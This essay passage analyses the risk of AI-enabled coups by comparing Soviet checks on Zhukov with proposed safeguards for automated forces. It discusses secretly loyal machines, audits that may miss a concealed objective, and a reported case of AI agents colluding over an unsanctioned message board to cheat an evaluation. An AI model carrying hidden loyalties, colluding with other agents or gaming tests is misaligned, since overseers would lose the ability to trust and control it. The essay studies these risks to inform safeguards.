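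The plotter could succeed by controlling only part of the force. In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an interview on the AI safety research podcast AXRP, Davidson said that 10 per cent of the machines could be enough if they were secretly loyal to the plotter and the other 90 per cent did nothing in a constitutional crisis.

All of this depends on AI far more capable than anything available when the report was written, and most of it also depends on armies or governments using such systems widely. The report noted that many researchers and industry leaders thought AI could plausibly surpass human experts within five or ten years, and that others disagreed. Its scenarios are hypothetical, and nobody has staged a coup in this way. The report makes a good case that such a coup could become possible but does not estimate how likely it is.

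### The proposed safeguards

Most of the proposed safeguards would put other people back between a leader and his machines. One proposal is that no one person should command enough autonomous weapons to stage a coup. An army could keep its existing chain of command and give each junior officer a small group of machines, so that a general could command a large number only through human subordinates. Alternatively, a large group of machines could act together, but only on orders that several officials had approved and that a court might be able to veto.

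Developers would train the machines to follow the law, and so to refuse illegal orders. A more tentative proposal would bar autonomous weapons from firing on a country's own citizens, leaving human soldiers to deal with any domestic uprising. Another proposal is a remote off-switch that works independently of the AI. That would create a new post worth capturing, since whoever held the switch could also disable the machines defending the government.

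One proposed safeguard against secret loyalties is to buy from several suppliers who use AI from different developers. Three competing robot makers would give little protection if they had all designed their products with the same company's AI. Under the same proposals, outside auditors would examine the models, their training data and the code. Developers would divide the work among separate teams and check regularly that nobody had tampered with a finished model. To keep a small group from monopolising the best systems, governments and companies would share them with legislators, auditors and other trusted parties, protect whistleblowers, and avoid merging all advanced AI development into one national project.

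The authors admit that some of these rules would be hard to write. It is unclear what a machine should do when two authorities disagree about what the law requires, and a system that refused too readily would be of little use in a war. They also acknowledge that a determined leader could remove many of the safeguards on his way to power, but argue that he could not remove all of them alone, since some depend on a contract with a supplier or on other officials who would lose influence. They think many leaders would seize power only if an easy opportunity arose.

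### The checks of 1957 without subordinates

In 1957 the party's leaders learned what Zhukov was doing partly because Zheltov reported to the Central Committee as well as to his minister. An automated force could have a similar reporting line, and in some ways a better one. A political officer had a career to protect and had to stay on reasonable terms with his commander, whereas a machine can record every order it receives and send the record elsewhere at once. But the record is useful only if the commander cannot alter it, withhold it or dismiss the person who reads it, as Zhukov threatened to dismiss Zheltov.

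An automated force would have few subordinates who could talk. A Soviet officer with suspicions could go to the party, as Mamsurov reportedly did over the sabotage school. A drone will report a suspicious order only if somebody has designed it to, as Forethought recommends. According to Forethought's report, today's military AI systems only follow instructions, and their human operators are responsible for keeping within the law. Programmers, technicians and the suppliers' staff could still talk, and they might know a great deal. But there would be fewer of them than officers in a Soviet division, and the commander might choose some of them himself.

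A commander of automated forces could still have rivals. If one general commanded the autonomous aircraft, another the armoured vehicles and a third the garrison of the capital, each would have reason to expose the others, as Konev and Malinovsky had reason to denounce Zhukov. The marshals' speeches against Zhukov discouraged any officer who might have backed him, but a denunciation would not deter machines. To stop a rival who had already given his orders, the other generals would need forces of their own or the power to block his.

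The Central Committee could dismiss Zhukov because he and his officers accepted its decision. A parliament or party committee could still vote to dismiss the commander of an automated force, but the vote would take effect only if the machines stopped acting on his orders. It would have little effect if they were built to obey only him. If his authorisation codes expired on dismissal and his successor received new ones, removing him could be quicker and safer than any method available to Khrushchev, who first had to win over the officers.

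The comparison is weakest when the danger comes from the ruler. The party built its controls to protect its leaders from generals, whereas Davidson and his co-authors worry at least as much about heads of state and company executives. In October 1964 the Central Committee could vote Khrushchev out because the defence minister and the KGB chairman had already abandoned him. A leader with sole control of automated guards and troops would not have depended on either man.

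### How many people have to keep quiet

The fewer people a plot needs, the less likely it is that one of them will stop or expose it. Suppose a plot needs fifty people, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of refusing to take part or reporting it. The chance that at least one of them refuses or reports it is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92 per cent. If machines take over most of the work and the plot needs only three people, that chance falls to about 14 per cent.

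The figure of 5 per cent is only an illustration. The calculation assumes that everyone is equally likely to refuse, that each person decides independently, and that one refusal or report would stop the plot. A plotter would choose the people least likely to refuse, which lowers the figure. But people who fear that somebody else will report the plot first have a strong reason to report it themselves, which raises the figure.

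Independence is the most important of these assumptions. Suppose instead that the plotter draws his people from a single close-knit group, such as a guard regiment that owes him everything. There is a 90 per cent chance that the group is completely loyal and nobody in it would ever refuse. There is a 10 per cent chance that its loyalty has cracked, in which case each member has an even chance of refusing. Each person still has a 5 per cent chance of refusing overall, but the results are very different:

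| Assumption | Chance of stopping a plot of fifty | Chance of stopping a plot of three |
|---|---|---|
| Independent decisions, one refusal or report is enough | 92% | 14% |
| Independent decisions, three refusals or reports are needed | 46% | About 0.01% |
| Shared loyalty, one refusal or report is enough | 10% | 9% |
| Everyone always decides alike | 5% | 5% |

Fifty people who share the same loyalty are hardly a better safeguard against a coup than three. Under the Soviet system of overlapping controls, the colonel, his political officer and the KGB's informers owed their positions to different superiors, so a plotter who won over one of them did not automatically win over the others.

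Identical machines belong in the bottom row of the table. A thousand drones running the same software would tend to respond to an order in the same way, so they would offer little more protection than one drone. Buying from independent developers could make their responses more varied. Identical responses could also work against the plotter. If the developers had reliably trained the software to refuse illegal orders, he would gain nothing by trying another drone.

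However, a machine's refusal to join a coup may not be enough to stop it. Davidson estimates that a plotter could succeed with a tenth of the machines if the rest did nothing. In that case, a drone that stayed in its hangar would not hinder the coup, but one that alerted the legislature might.

### Whether machines are easier to audit than officers

There is a good case that machines would be easier to check than a human commander. Khrushchev had to guess what Zhukov would do in a crisis. An auditor could put an AI system through thousands of simulated crises, change one detail of an order at a time, and repeat the tests after every update. The auditor could also take a digital fingerprint of the approved version and check later that the machines were still running it. Logs would record who had given each order, so the auditor would not have to rely on conflicting recollections, such as Zhukov's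 and Mikoyan's accounts of June 1957.

A system with a secret loyalty might behave perfectly in every test. Forethought warns that auditors may have weaker AI than the developer they are checking, or may not see enough of how the developer built the system. Testing at the time of purchase could also come too late if the AI that helped design the weapon had been compromised years earlier. If one developer were far ahead of the rest, it might be the only one able to audit its own systems.

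An audit's success depends greatly on how much the auditor can see. Forethought wants auditors to build on an experiment by Samuel Marks and colleagues (2025), who trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three teams found it with access to the model itself and its training data, while the fourth, which could only use the model from outside, failed. The researchers had planted the objective with today's methods, so we can't infer from their result whether an audit would find one that a much more capable AI had concealed.

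A recent investigation shows both the value and the limits of outside checks. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined how AI agents at the developer OpenAI used an unsanctioned message board to co-ordinate a break-in at another company. The investigators, two from METR, which tests AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. The agents were not working for a plotter. According to SC Media UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations*, they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how a test they were taking was scored.

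Outsiders could use the agents' records to study their behaviour and reasoning afterwards, which nobody could do for Zhukov's conversations in the summer of 1957. But agents that were supposed to work separately had acted together, so designers cannot assume that machines will act independently just because they have no permitted way to communicate. The investigators also depended on OpenAI, the company they were investigating. It could redact their report, though they stated that it had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted otherwise. It did not pay them, but it gave them about $400,000 worth of access to its AI models for the work.

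It also matters who receives the auditor's findings. The Main Political Directorate reported on commanders to the party's leaders, and nobody expected it to report on the leaders to the public. An auditor who answered only to a president could likewise discover that a supplier had built loyalty to its chief executive into the machines, or that a general had given himself extra codes. But if the machines put the president's orders above the law, the auditor could report this only to the president. Researchers at Forethought want the findings to go to several bodies, including legislators from all the major parties. A wider body could make a difference even in the Soviet Union, as the Central Committee did in June 1957.

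The American government has begun to check AI models for its own purposes. MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI* describes Pentagon guidance from October 2026 that applies a presidential order on "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality" to contracts for language models. If the department believes a model's output breaks these principles, it can send the supplier a written notice, and the supplier has 15 business days to respond. Any buyer may reasonably check what it has bought, and these terms do not require loyalty to anyone. But they make the executive branch the judge of whether a model is neutral, and auditors meant to protect the public from that branch would have to work for somebody else.

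### Rules and disputes in late 2026

International talks on autonomous weapons have so far produced no binding rules. According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), a five-day conference in Geneva in November 2026 gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument on such weapons and recommend whether it should be binding. The conference reviewed the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026) reported that about 100 countries had wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The convention requires the consent of all 128 parties.

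Campaigners had asked for much more. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), issued with Amnesty International and the coalition Stop Killer Robots, called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a new protocol. The groups mainly wanted to protect civilians from machines that select and attack targets by themselves. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that a person who activates such a weapon may not know exactly what it will strike, or when.

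Such rules would help against a coup only indirectly. They are meant to keep a human in control of the use of force, and one general who approved every strike himself might satisfy them while commanding an entire army of machines. But if the rules required close supervision of each weapon, the army would need many operators, and a plot would again need closer to fifty people than three.

American lawmakers have considered a similar requirement. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) reported in June, in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, that Senator Mark Kelly had added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep humans in authority over lethal force. In mid-November, Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) called the bill's future uncertain.

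The Pentagon's existing guidelines are not binding either. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) summarises a review by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's spending watchdog, which surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Four said that their project's requirements did not match the department's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system in use. The Pentagon had filled only three of the ten posts in the division that helps to teach those principles. The sample was small, and some projects were at an early stage. But logs can't restrain a commander unless someone reads them, and the Soviet party had at least kept its political officers' posts filled.

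The fiercest dispute was over whether a supplier may limit how the military uses its AI. In January 2026 the Pentagon asked Anthropic for unrestricted use of its Claude models for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, saying AI was not yet reliable enough for such weapons. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth then declared the company a supply chain risk, a label that bars its products from defence work. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes the Justice Department's Todd Blanche, who wrote that operational control belonged to the commander-in-chief and the Defence Department, "not a tech company".

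In August a federal judge in San Francisco found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views. She called the record behind the government's actions "slim" in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk under a different law. According to Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority thought the Pentagon had reasonably feared that Anthropic might change Claude's design to stop it from performing military tasks. The Straits Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of AI startup Anthropic* adds that the majority took seriously the possibility that an over-restricted model would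 shut down mid-operation.

Professional soldiers also argued for one-man command on the ground that a commander who answers for a battle needs to know that nobody else can halt it. The court majority's concern about Anthropic as a supplier is close to Forethought's worry about secret loyalties, although Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a law firm's commentary, notes that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government's version of Claude after delivery. The court found it enough that the company had trained the model and could in theory send updates.

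The dispute weakens Forethought's argument that limits in a supplier's contract would last because a government could not rewrite them alone. The Pentagon did not need to rewrite Anthropic's limits, because it could stop using Anthropic's products and turn to other suppliers. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports a related warning from 17 former officials that companies will hesitate to adopt safeguards if the Pentagon can punish them for ones it dislikes. But a company's managers are no more accountable to the public than Zheltov was, and it is hard to see why they should decide how an elected government defends the country. A legislature could set the same limits more legitimately. The Pentagon's preferred wording, "all lawful purposes", would not permit a coup, but it leaves open who decides what is lawful in a crisis.

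Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. On 18 November the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

Hegseth wants a single command for autonomous warfare by October 2027. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Pentagon Seeks To Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* (2026), another law firm's analysis, the president could create the command under existing law but would have to notify Congress within 60 days. The Senate would also have to confirm its commander. The plan could put more autonomous weapons under one officer than Forethought would consider safe. So far, though, the Pentagon appears to want to fit the machines into the existing services, which would keep most of the money for buying them.

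Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reports that a memo published on 3 December calls for plans, due by early January, to name a commander whom the president could nominate. A Senate vote on the nominee would give people outside the executive branch a say in who commands the new forces, much as the Soviet party approved the most senior military appointments. The vote would not determine whether the machines stopped taking orders from a commander after his dismissal.
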